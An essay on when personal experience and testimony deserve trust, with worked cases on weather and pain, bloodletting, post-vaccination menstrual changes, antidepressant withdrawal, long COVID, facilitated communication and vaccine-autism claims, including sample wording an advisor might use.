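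A later smartphone study, Cloudy with a Chance of Pain, looked for smaller effects. Dixon, Beukenhorst and colleagues (2019), in *How the weather affects the pain of citizen scientists*, had people across the UK record their pain every day and used their phones' locations to find their local weather. The main analysis, of 2,658 people, compared days when a person's pain jumped by at least two points on a five-point scale with that person's other days in the same month, so differences between people couldn't produce the result.

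Each rise of 10 percentage points in relative humidity went with 14% higher odds of a jump in pain. Lower air pressure and stronger wind had smaller associations, and temperature and rainfall had none. The worst combination of weather raised the odds by just over 20% compared with an average day. For someone with a 3% chance of a jump in pain on an average day, the chance would rise to about 3.6%. Low mood went with roughly four times the odds, though pain can also cause low mood.

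The participants knew what the study was about and could see the weather. Dixon and colleagues reply that most people blamed cold and rain, so biased reporting should have produced links with those. This partly answers the concern, but people can also feel dampness and wind. The link with air pressure appeared only among those who strongly believed in the weather's effects, which is what bias would produce. The link with humidity appeared regardless of what people believed, so it is more credible.

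The average could also hide people who respond differently. Yimer, Schultz and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in the association between weather and pain severity*, analysed 6,213 participants in the same study individually. About 6% had more pain when it was colder and 5% when it was warmer, so the two groups nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of these people may have shown the pattern by chance. For most participants, the data couldn't show whether they were sensitive to the weather. The average effect of humidity was equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.04, which Redelmeier and Tversky would probably have missed.

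Other researchers disagree about whether weather is linked to joint pain at all. The University of Sydney's *No clear link between weather and common muscle and joint symptoms* (2024) describes a review of studies with more than 15,000 participants. The review found no link with knee, hip or lower back pain, though hot, dry weather may double the risk of a gout flare. *Association between weather features and symptoms in hand osteoarthritis* also reports no significant link with pain. But Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Associations between weather conditions and osteoarthritis pain* that 13 of 14 studies linked pain to at least one feature of the weather.

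That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues counted a study as agreeing if it found a link with any weather feature, and a study that tests five unrelated features has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. They also found more pain at higher air pressure, the opposite of the smartphone result, after excluding a study whose results differed from the other three. Humidity has the most consistent support, but *The Influence of Meteorological Factors on Osteoarthritis Symptoms and Physical Activity* cites a two-year Dutch study in which humidity explained less than 1% of the variation in hip pain.

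So patients were probably right that weather can matter but wrong about how much. An advisor could say, "Damp weather may make joint pain slightly worse on average, and a few people may be more sensitive. To find out whether you are, you could score your pain every evening for a few months, including the good days, and only then compare the scores with the weather records."

### When can we trust practised judgement?

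People in a trade have an advantage over people posting about a remedy, because they do the same thing many times and can learn from the results. Whether they learn depends on what they can tell from them.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation has to contain regular signs of what will happen next, and people need enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or predict distant political events usually don't, because the signs are too unreliable. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the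 conditions are met.

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

A baker who judges dough by its feel meets both conditions, but a careers adviser may never learn what became of most clients. The same person can be an expert on one question and not on another. A baker's opinion on whether sourdough is healthier than other bread deserves little extra weight, because bakers don't observe their customers' long-term health.

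Rare harms are especially hard to learn about from practice. Suppose an electrician's shortcut causes a fire in one house out of a thousand. An electrician who has used it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having caused a fire, and might not hear about one that started years later. That electrician can sincerely say "I've done it this way for twenty years," but this is almost no evidence that the shortcut is safe. Fire investigators can judge the risk much better because they see the failures of many electricians.

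Agreement within the trade may not add much either. If every electrician in a town learned the shortcut from the same teacher, their opinions are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, their opinions are worth at most two independent ones, no matter how many electricians agree.

### Cassava, sheep and bloodletting

Three well-known practices differ in what their practitioners could learn from the results:

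| Practice | What people could observe | What was hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cassava | Bitter taste and sickness soon after eating | The cause of poisoning that builds up over years |
| Farming sheep on the Cumbrian fells | The state of the flock and the grass, year after year | Radioactive caesium |
| Bloodletting | A calmer patient, within minutes | How the patient would have done without it |

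Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, releases cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon make it safe to eat. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and let the solids sit for two more days before baking them.

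Boiling alone can remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. A cook who skipped the remaining steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. The damage from small doses of cyanide, such as thyroid and nerve problems, can take years to appear, and by then it is hard to connect to cooking. Her own experience would therefore favour the shortcut, but she is safer following the custom, even if she can't explain it.

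Henrich argues that customs improve without anyone understanding them. People copy healthy and successful neighbours, and families with good methods do better, so those methods spread over generations. This is plausible, but nobody watched it happen, and people may also have worked out some of the steps by noticing who fell ill. The process is also slow and doesn't work everywhere. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods for processing it, and some African communities still suffer from cyanide poisoning centuries later.

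An AI advisor therefore shouldn't tell someone to drop a traditional step in preparing a poisonous food just because they can't explain it. The case for keeping the step is strong because the food is known to be dangerous and the only drawback of the step is the time it takes. The case would be much weaker for a custom that carries its own risks.

The sheep farmers had good feedback on some questions and none on others. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there for three weeks, because its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. They based this on clay soils, which bind caesium. In the hills' acidic, peaty soils, plants kept taking it up, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

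The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with the scientists in *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996). Some officials suggested keeping sheep in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew that the valley grass would soon run out. One adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said sheep wouldn't eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral spread on the ground would reduce their uptake of caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition if penned in, which would spoil the comparison, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

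The farmers deserved more trust than the visiting experts on grazing and the behaviour of their flocks. They had no comparable experience of caesium, which nobody can see or smell, so they had to depend on other people's instruments. Many suspected that some of it came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Researchers who later measured the caesium attributed part of it to older sources, including that fire. But the farmers suspected the site because they distrusted it and knew its history of secrecy, so the fact that they were partly right isn't evidence that sheep farming helps people identify sources of radiation.

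Doctors who practised bloodletting had long experience, many patients and immediate feedback. Bleeding can slow a feverish patient down and make them faint, which looks like relief. Most patients with ordinary fevers then recovered, as they would have anyway. If a patient died, the doctor could conclude that the bleeding had come too late.

de Barra and colleagues point out a further problem, which is that the dead drop out of view. Suppose that of 100 patients left alone, 60 recover, 30 remain ill and 10 die. Of 100 who are bled, 55 recover, 10 remain ill and 35 die. Among the survivors, 85% of the bled patients are well, compared with 67% of the others. A doctor who judged by the former patients still living in town would recommend the treatment that killed more than three times as many.

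In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis counted deaths as well as recoveries among 77 patients with pneumonia. Doctors had bled all of them, so he couldn't compare bleeding with no bleeding. Of the 41 bled in the first four days, 18 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 bled later (25%). The comparison was not randomised, and the patients bled early may have been sicker. Louis still thought bleeding had some use, but concluded that it did far less good than doctors believed.

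## When experience was wrongly dismissed

Authorities sometimes give people's reports less weight than they deserve. In three recent cases, researchers later measured what people had described. In all three, people were right that something was happening to them, but their reports were a poor guide to how common it was.

### Periods after COVID-19 vaccination

Early in 2021, people who had just had a COVID-19 vaccine began posting on social media about heavy, late or unexpected periods. According to *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* (Lee, Junkins and colleagues, 2022), doctors and public health experts told reporters that there was "no data" or "no biological mechanism" to support a link, or blamed stress.

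There was no data because the vaccine trials hadn't collected any. Trials typically monitor side effects closely for only seven days, and the later follow-up didn't cover periods. Someone vaccinated just after a period wouldn't expect the next one for about three weeks. The claim about mechanisms was wrong. Vaccines provoke inflammation, which can affect the hormones that time the cycle and the repair of the womb lining. A 1913 study had linked a typhoid vaccine to late, missed or heavy periods in more than half of the women studied.

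By 2 September 2021, the UK medicines regulator had received more than 30,000 reports of changed periods or unexpected bleeding after covid-19 vaccination, according to BMJ Group's *Link between menstrual changes after covid-19 vaccination is plausible*. The regulator said its data didn't support a link, because the number of reports was low given how many people had been vaccinated and how common menstrual problems are anyway. But that comparison is only informative if most people who notice such changes report them, which is very unlikely. In the United States, fewer than 200 people had done so by May 2021.

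Lee and colleagues opened an online survey in April 2021 that spread through Twitter and news coverage. They analysed 39,129 responses. Of people with regular periods, 42% reported a heavier flow after vaccination and 44% reported no change. Some people who no longer had periods also bled, including 66% of the 238 postmenopausal respondents who weren't taking hormones. Over half of respondents noticed changes more than a week after their first dose, when the close monitoring in a trial would have ended.

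As Lee and colleagues stress, the 42% isn't an estimate of how often this happens, because people whose periods had changed had more reason to answer. In *Menstrual cycle phase and its association with COVID-19 vaccine outcomes*, Cooper, Boniface and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,474 users of a period-tracking app, and only 11% listed a changed period among the side effects of their first dose. The questions were different, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

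To measure the change, researchers needed records that people had made without knowing how they would be used. *Association Between Menstrual Cycle Length and Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination* (Edelman, Boniface and colleagues, 2022) used data from Natural Cycles, an app whose users log their periods as they happen. For 2,403 vaccinated users, the researchers compared the length of the cycle in which each person had a dose with that person's average over the three cycles before vaccination. They made a similar comparison for 1,556 users who stayed unvaccinated.

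| Cycle | Extra days compared with unvaccinated users | 98.75% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First dose | 0.64 | 0.27 to 1.01 |
| Second dose | 0.79 | 0.40 to 1.18 |
| Both doses in the same cycle | 2.32 | 1.59 to 3.04 |

Cycle length hardly changed among unvaccinated users, so general pandemic stress can't explain the difference. Of the 358 users who had both doses in one cycle, 10.6% had a cycle at least eight days longer than usual, compared with 4.3% of unvaccinated users. Two cycles later, the two-dose group's cycle length was back to normal.

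Even these small figures may be too high. A long cycle contains more days on which a vaccination appointment can fall, so the cycles in which people get vaccinated will be longer than average even if the vaccine does nothing. If someone's cycles average 29 days with a standard deviation of 3 days, the expected excess is:

variance / mean = 9/29 ≈ 0.3 days

The unvaccinated group doesn't correct for this, because the researchers used each person's fourth cycle, regardless of its dates. The bias is larger for people who had both doses in one cycle. If the doses are 21 days apart, only a cycle longer than 21 days can include both, and the expected excess becomes 9/(29 − 21), or about 1.1 days.

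The same team acknowledges this kind of bias in a later paper, *Timing of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination* (Edelman, Boniface and colleagues, 2024), which found that cycles were a day longer in people who had their first dose before ovulation, but not in people who had it afterwards. They argue that the bias would have shown up in both groups. This is only a partial answer, because the part of the cycle after ovulation varies much less in length, so the bias would be small in people vaccinated then. The vaccine probably does delay some periods, but by well under a day on average. *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines* (Dorjee, Sadoff and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of cycle length and found an increase of 0.34 days after the first dose and 0.62 after the second, with no increase in the following cycle.

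The app study found no change in how long people bled, but it didn't measure how heavily they bled. Evidence on heavier bleeding is mixed. *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* (Smaardijk, Jajou and colleagues, 2024) cites a Norwegian study in which heavy bleeding was 1.9 times as common after the first dose as before it, and two other studies that found no association between vaccination and flow. In Dorjee and colleagues' pooled data, the risk of a heavier flow was 7% to 9% higher after vaccination, but the increase was not statistically significant.

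*Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual bleeding disturbances among women of fertile age* (Magnus, Caspersen and colleagues, 2024) used the health records of 666,467 Norwegian women. GPs diagnosed menstrual problems 29% more often after vaccination. When the researchers left out women who never had the vaccine, the difference shrank to 3%, with a plausible range from 4% lower to 10% higher. This suggests that most of the original gap came from other differences between women who chose vaccination and women who didn't. But a woman with one heavy period may never mention it to a GP, so a brief change could easily be missing from these records.

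In October 2022, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided that there was "at least a reasonable possibility" of a causal link between heavy menstrual bleeding and the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. EMA's *COVID-19 vaccines safety update* (2022) lists the bleeding as a side effect of unknown frequency, usually temporary and not serious. The evidence included a few women who bled heavily after one dose and again after the next. EMA found no sign that the menstrual changes affect fertility.

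Lee and colleagues report that denying the change fuelled people's concerns, while anti-vaccine campaigners blurred the difference between an odd period and infertility. In mid-2021 an advisor could have said: "Many people have noticed this. The trials didn't collect data on periods, so nobody knows how common it is, but a vaccine could plausibly disturb a cycle or two. There's no evidence that it harms fertility. A doctor should check any bleeding after menopause, whatever you think the cause is."

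### Stopping antidepressants

People who stop taking antidepressants often report dizziness, nausea, anxiety or sensations like electric shocks, and some say the symptoms last for months. Before 2019, guidance from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, described withdrawal symptoms as usually mild and over in about a week, but said they could be severe if the drug was stopped suddenly. A doctor who relied on this would tend to interpret longer-lasting symptoms as the depression coming back, and put the patient back on the drug.

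In a 2019 review, James Davies and John Read estimated that 56% of people who stop taking antidepressants have withdrawal symptoms, and that nearly half of those people describe them as severe. NICE revised its guidance that year. In 2024 a larger review by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues put the figure at 31%, with about 3% having severe symptoms. It also found that 17% of people who stopped taking a placebo had symptoms, so the drug could account for symptoms in about 14 people in 100.

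One reason for the gap is that Davies and Read relied partly on online surveys, which attract people who have had trouble. Another is the nocebo effect in people who know they have stopped a drug. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* gives both reasons for a similar gap, in which about 55% of people had symptoms in surveys and unblinded studies, compared with 30% in double-blind studies.

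In the 2024 review, the 31% figure is how likely someone is to feel ill after stopping, and the 14% figure is the part of that risk that the drug causes.

Critics say that even 31% is too low for many patients. In *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (2025), Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 review and reached a higher estimate. They mainly object that many trials give people the drug for only weeks or months, whereas half of UK users have taken it for more than a year and almost half of US users for more than five. In *Double counting, double standards* (2025), Baethge, Bschor and Henssler reply that the critics threw out data from 97% of patients and ignored the placebo results.

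Both sides have a point. Suppose that withdrawal caused by the drug affects 10% of people who took it briefly and 40% of people who took it for years. If nine in ten trial participants took it briefly, the trial average will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. That would be correct for the trial participants but far too low for long-term users. Ignoring the placebo results would also be a mistake, because long-term users can have symptoms that the drug didn't cause.

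Averages can also hide severe cases. A 2025 review by Michail Kalfas and colleagues found that, in the first week, people who stopped an antidepressant had on average about one more symptom than people who stopped a placebo or stayed on the drug. That could mean one extra symptom for everybody, or ten extra symptoms for one person in ten. *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* reported that 50% of people who stopped had four or more symptoms, compared with 21% of a control group. That difference of 29 percentage points is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 8 to 72.

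Evidence on long-lasting withdrawal is even thinner. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found only seven studies of symptoms that lasted at least six weeks. One small study put the prevalence at 15%. Canada's depression guideline, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, now says that up to half of long-term users may have withdrawal symptoms, which usually start within days, are mild to moderate and end within a few weeks. It also says that some people report severe symptoms lasting several months or longer.

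The patients were right that withdrawal can be severe and long, and the older guidance was too reassuring. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such withdrawal happens to people who have taken the drugs for years.

Details in a patient's report can help distinguish withdrawal from relapse. Low mood is weak evidence, because both can cause it. Electric-shock sensations that begin two days after the last tablet are much stronger evidence of withdrawal, because depression rarely causes them. An advisor could say, "That sounds more like withdrawal than depression coming back. It usually eases within weeks, but it can last longer. I'd ask your prescriber soon about restarting at a dose that suited you and reducing it more slowly. If you have thoughts of suicide, you need help straight away."

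### Long COVID

In the first months of the pandemic, the public heard that most people with COVID-19 would recover within two weeks. This could be true even if millions stayed ill for much longer, but it didn't explain why someone was still exhausted in week six. *Patient-Led Research Collaborative* (McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) describes how such people found each other. On 13 April 2020, Fiona Lowenstein wrote about slow recoveries in the New York Times, and thousands of readers joined an online support group.

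*How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021) traces what happened next. Callard and Perego both had the illness. Elisa Perego used the hashtag #LongCovid in May 2020, and within a few months the name had spread from patients to journalists and then to doctors and officials. By December 2020 NICE had published a guideline on the condition.

Patients also did some of the early research. *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort* reports an online survey by members of the support group, in which 3,762 people who had fallen ill by May 2020 described their symptoms over seven months. Nearly three-quarters had no positive test, partly because tests were scarce in the first wave, so some of them may have had a different illness.

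These reports were good evidence that COVID-19 could cause a long illness. Many came from previously healthy people who fell ill at about the same time, and the reports began before people had a well-known story to copy. They could not show how common long illness was, because people who recovered in ten days had no reason to join a support group.

Estimates of how common long Covid is still vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. *Persistent symptoms after Covid-19* (Ladds, Rushforth and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of patients with symptoms beyond three or four weeks at about 10%. *Accessing care for Long Covid* cites estimates of 325 to 606 million people worldwide and 1.9 million in the UK in March 2023. The UK figure counts anyone who reported symptoms for at least four weeks. NICE distinguishes symptoms lasting 4 to 12 weeks from those lasting longer.

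Tiredness and muscle pain are also common in people who have never had COVID-19, so a good estimate of how often the infection causes them needs a comparison group. In a large 2022 Dutch study by Aranka Ballering and colleagues, 21.4% of people who caught COVID-19 had at least one clearly worse symptom three to five months later, but so did 8.7% of similar people who hadn't caught it. The infection therefore accounted for long-lasting symptoms in about 13 in 100 of those infected. The study began before most people had been vaccinated, and the figure may well differ for later infections.

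The causes are also unsettled. Researchers have proposed remnants of the virus, a misdirected immune response, tiny blood clots and damage to the nerves that control heart rate. The name may well cover several illnesses. Patients' experience established that the illness exists, but it can't be used to determine which of these explanations are correct.

### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*). Testimonial injustice happens when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social group. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* recounts her example of a white police officer who stops a black driver and, out of racial prejudice, doesn't believe the driver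 owns the car.

We can measure this error with Bayes' rule. Suppose a patient would report heavy bleeding 90% of the time if she had it and 5% of the time if she didn't. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the probability that she has it from 50% to 95%. A doctor who thinks women exaggerate might treat the ratio as 2 and raise the probability to only 67%. Without good evidence for that discount, the doctor has treated the patient unjustly and lost information.

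Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, apply this idea to medicine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A listener who gives someone less credibility than they deserve, because of a prejudice about their group, wrongs them as a knower.
2. Negative stereotypes about ill people are common in healthcare. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, Carel and Kidd describe patients being seen as "cognitively unreliable" or "emotionally compromised".
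3. These stereotypes lead health professionals to give patients' testimony less credibility than it deserves.
4. So ill people are especially vulnerable to testimonial injustice.

The first premise is plausible, but it is harder to tell how often the third is true. Kidd and Carel start from patients' persistent complaints that nobody listens to them. These complaints are good evidence that many patients feel ignored, but the patients usually can't see why. *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare* says that dismissing a patient's testimony is testimonial injustice only if the listener would have given the same testimony more weight from someone outside the stereotyped group.

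By that test, some dismissals are mistakes but not injustices. *The Long or the Post of It?* lists several reasons why long COVID went unrecognised at first, including the urgency of treating people who were dying and a shortage of research on how patients fared later. Those reasons don't depend on prejudice. Prejudice more plausibly explains the menstrual case, since medicine has long neglected such complaints, but experts may also have feared discouraging vaccination.

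Psychiatric patients' complaints are especially easy to dismiss because a doctor can treat them as symptoms. If a patient says that stopping a drug has made them anxious, and the doctor takes the anxiety as proof that they still need the drug, no report of anxiety can count against the doctor's view.

Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to understand an experience, or to explain it to others, because prejudice has left a gap in a society's shared concepts. Whether or not prejudice caused the gap in the case of long COVID, naming the illness helped patients. People who'd had only a list of odd symptoms could now search for other cases and ask a doctor about a recognisable problem. Rushforth, Ladds and colleagues (2021), in *Long Covid*, studied how patients told persuasive stories about the new illness. Of the 114 patients they heard from, 45 were health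 professionals, who could describe it in terms that doctors took seriously.

### Do some positions reveal more?

Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, which holds that people in some social positions, especially disadvantaged ones, can notice facts that people in more powerful positions tend to miss. Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that research becomes more objective when its questions come from the lives of people it has usually left out.

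People in different positions see different samples, so patients can notice things that doctors and researchers miss. In April 2020 a hospital doctor mostly saw people who were dangerously ill. Hospitals rarely saw the people who stayed moderately ill at home for months, but those people were very visible to each other. People who have periods were likely to notice that their periods had changed, while the trial designers had not thought to ask about this.

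The disadvantaged position isn't necessarily better for every question. Members of a long COVID support group see very few of the people who recover quickly, so they could easily overestimate how common the illness is. Many standpoint theorists accept such limits. Alison Wylie, for example, argued in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) that being in a disadvantaged position doesn't automatically make someone right. The theory is most convincing as advice on whom to ask and what to measure. If vaccine researchers had followed it, they would have asked trial participants about their periods and could have compared the answers with those of a control group.

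### When is doubt fair?

An obvious objection to Kidd and Carel is that some testimony, such as a known liar's, deserves less credibility. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* also points out that doctors need reliable generalisations to make diagnoses, so not every stereotype is unjust. For instance, people with insomnia tend to underestimate how much they sleep, and a doctor who allows for this isn't prejudiced against them.

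Doubting a person's account is fair only if the doubt rests on evidence about that kind of claim. Evidence that people misjudge how long they sleep is no reason to doubt them about a rash. A fair listener also stops relying on the general finding when there is better evidence about the individual, such as a diary or a sleep recording.

These three cases are well known partly because later research supported the patients. They show that authorities can be wrong to dismiss experience, but not how often a dismissed report turns out to be right. Someone who defends a new claim by saying "they denied long COVID too" has given very little evidence for it.

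As with statins and phone signals, believing someone about a symptom doesn't mean accepting their view of its cause. A patient who said in 2021 that her period was ten days late was almost certainly right. Her suspicion that the vaccine had delayed it was reasonable but uncertain, since about one in twenty unvaccinated app users also had a cycle at least eight days longer or shorter than usual. If she concluded that she had become infertile, a doctor could fairly reject that conclusion, provided the doctor believed her about the period and explained that such changes usually pass within a cycle or two.

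## When experience was wrongly trusted

Trusting experience too much can do as much harm as dismissing it too readily. Parents, teachers and doctors have honestly reported what they saw and drawn conclusions that split up families or put babies at risk.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, wrist or arm of someone who can't speak, often an autistic person, while that person points to letters. The Australian educator Rosemary Crossley developed the method in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an American education professor, popularized it in the United States around 1990. According to *Perspective*, a sympathetic account, helpers steady the person's movements, discourage impulsive typing and give emotional support. They should withdraw physical support as the person's typing improves.

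Families saw fluent sentences typed by children who had never spoken. Helpers felt the child's hand move towards the letters and believed they were only steadying it. They were sincere, but people can guide a hand without noticing. In *Clever Hands* (2003), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had students rest their fingers on a partner's and sense whether the partner wanted to press "yes" or "no" in answer to spoken questions. The partner worked for the researchers and couldn't hear the questions. The students still answered most of the easy questions correctly, and they gave the partner part of the credit.

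A tester can find out who is choosing the letters by asking about something the helper doesn't know. In a message-passing test, the person sees an object while the helper is out of the room, then is asked to type its name when the helper returns. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues used a similar method in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), with 12 residents of a New York institution and 9 helpers. Each resident saw a picture and was asked to type its name. The helper saw the same picture, a different one or none. Residents gave correct answers only when the helper had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word was often the name of the helper's picture.

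Supporters replied that tests make people anxious and that autistic people may have trouble finding words. Either could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not why the wrong answer named the picture the helper had seen. If there are ten pictures and an anxious person picks one of the nine wrong names at random, the chance that three wrong answers in a row all match what the helper saw is 1 in 9³, or 1 in 729.

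Most validation studies of facilitated communication, but not all, failed to confirm that the autistic person was the author, as Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) acknowledge in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a single-case study using motion sensors. In a 2001 review, Mark Mostert examined two favourable studies and rejected their claims. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* bases its case on the style of the messages. But a helper may unknowingly write differently for different people, as a novelist does for different characters, so style is much weaker evidence than a message-passing test.

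In 1992 Janyce Boynton, a speech clinician in Maine, was using facilitated communication to help a teenage girl type when the girl appeared to write that her family had sexually abused her. The authorities took the girl from her home. Howard Shane, a communication specialist, then showed Boynton and the girl different pictures, and the typed answers named the pictures Boynton saw. Boynton accepted that she had written the accusations herself, gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

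Similar methods, such as the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, have since become popular. The helper usually holds a letterboard instead of the person's arm, but can still give cues by moving the board or prompting. When Ralf Schlosser and colleagues looked for studies of rapid prompting in 2019, they found none that met their standards. The podcast *The Telepathy Tapes* (2024) presents nonspeaking autistic children who seem to read their mothers' minds, for example by spelling a word that only the mother has seen. A child would also spell that word if the mother were unknowingly choosing the letters.

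None of this shows that nonspeaking people have nothing to say. In a 2024 study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, 31 nonspeaking autistic people tapped flashing letters on a tablet without help, and their speed suggested that many knew how to spell. An advisor could tell a parent: "Your child may understand much more than they can say. But when this method has been tested, the helper has usually turned out to be choosing the words without realising it. A speech therapist could tell you about devices your child can use without a helper, and I wouldn't base any serious decision on the typed messages."

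### Vaccines and autism

Many parents of autistic children remember a child who was developing normally, had a vaccine and then stopped talking or making eye contact. Some autistic children do lose skills they once had. But parents often notice the first signs of autism in a child's second year, and children usually get their first dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at 12 to 15 months.

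A rough calculation shows how often the two would coincide by chance. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and about 1 in 31 will have an autism diagnosis by the age of eight. Suppose half of their parents first notice signs on some random day in the child's second year, and nine in ten of the children have the vaccine that year. The number of families who would notice the first signs within two weeks after the vaccine is:

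3,600,000 × 1/31 × 1/2 × 9/10 × 14/365 ≈ 2,000 a year

All of these parents would be telling the truth about what happened and when, even if the vaccine had no effect.

Signs of autism can also be present before anyone notices them. In 1994 Julie Osterling and Geraldine Dawson studied home videos of first birthday parties. From behaviour such as how often the children looked at other people, they correctly classified 10 of 11 children who were later diagnosed with autism and 10 of 11 who were not. Publicity affects memory too. *Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (2002), by Nick Andrews and colleagues, compared parents whose children had lost skills. Those whose child was diagnosed after the MMR scare began were more likely to remember the problems starting soon after the vaccine.

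The scare began in 1998 with a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues in *The Lancet* about 12 children, eight of whose parents blamed MMR. The paper had no comparison group, and the journal retracted it in 2010. Researchers in Denmark have since used national records to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children:

| Study | Children | Risk of autism if vaccinated, relative to unvaccinated | 95% confidence interval |
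|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, 2002 | 537,303 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |
| Hviid and colleagues, 2019 | 657,461 | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.02 |

The later study's results are consistent with an increase of at most about 2%. Families who already fear autism may avoid the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. But Hviid and colleagues found no increase among children with an autistic sibling, and no cluster of diagnoses after vaccination.

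### When an official source is wrong

Until November 2025, an AI advisor asked whether vaccines cause autism could have repeated the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) web page, which stated that studies had shown no link. On 19 November, officials replaced this with text saying that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out that infant vaccines cause it, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). In July 2026, they added that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism but kept the sentence about infant vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee, but pumps brakes*.

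The CDC's new text, *Autism and Vaccines*, is right that there is much less research on some infant vaccines than on MMR. A 2012 Institute of Medicine report found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. But researchers have tested the broader idea that too many vaccines in infancy cause autism. In 2013 Frank DeStefano and colleagues, two of whom worked at the CDC, compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no association between autism and the amount of immune-stimulating material in the vaccines they received by age two.

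The page also applies a double standard. It discounts the MMR studies partly because they are observational, but bases concern on much weaker observational evidence, that autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines have both risen since the 1980s. Many other things have risen over that period, and doctors have also widened the definition of autism. The page cites a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among some of the children in a large Danish study. But that study covered 50 disorders. Even if aluminium affected none of them, 50 tests would produce two or three statistically significant results by chance, and testing subgroups would produce more.

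The stored April 2026 version of the page still has the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", at the top, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. An official statement is good evidence only if officials would probably have written something else had the facts been different. Officials changed this statement without a major new study and kept the heading because of a political agreement, so neither the new statement nor the old heading is much evidence about vaccines.

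An advisor can still give weight to official bodies, but it should check what evidence they cite and whether independent experts agree. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the new claim false. In December 2025, a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research and again found no causal link. Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) reported that the US health department's own investigation had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

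If a parent asks about the page, an advisor could say: "I think the CDC's website is misleading when it says a link between vaccines and autism hasn't been ruled out. Studies of more than a million children found that autism was no more common among those who had the MMR vaccine than among those who hadn't. The first signs often appear at about the age when children get the vaccine, so many parents notice them soon after the vaccination."

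### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

For decades, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which we now know increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets published between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s almost all favoured the back or side, but from 1954 to 1988 many recommended the front.

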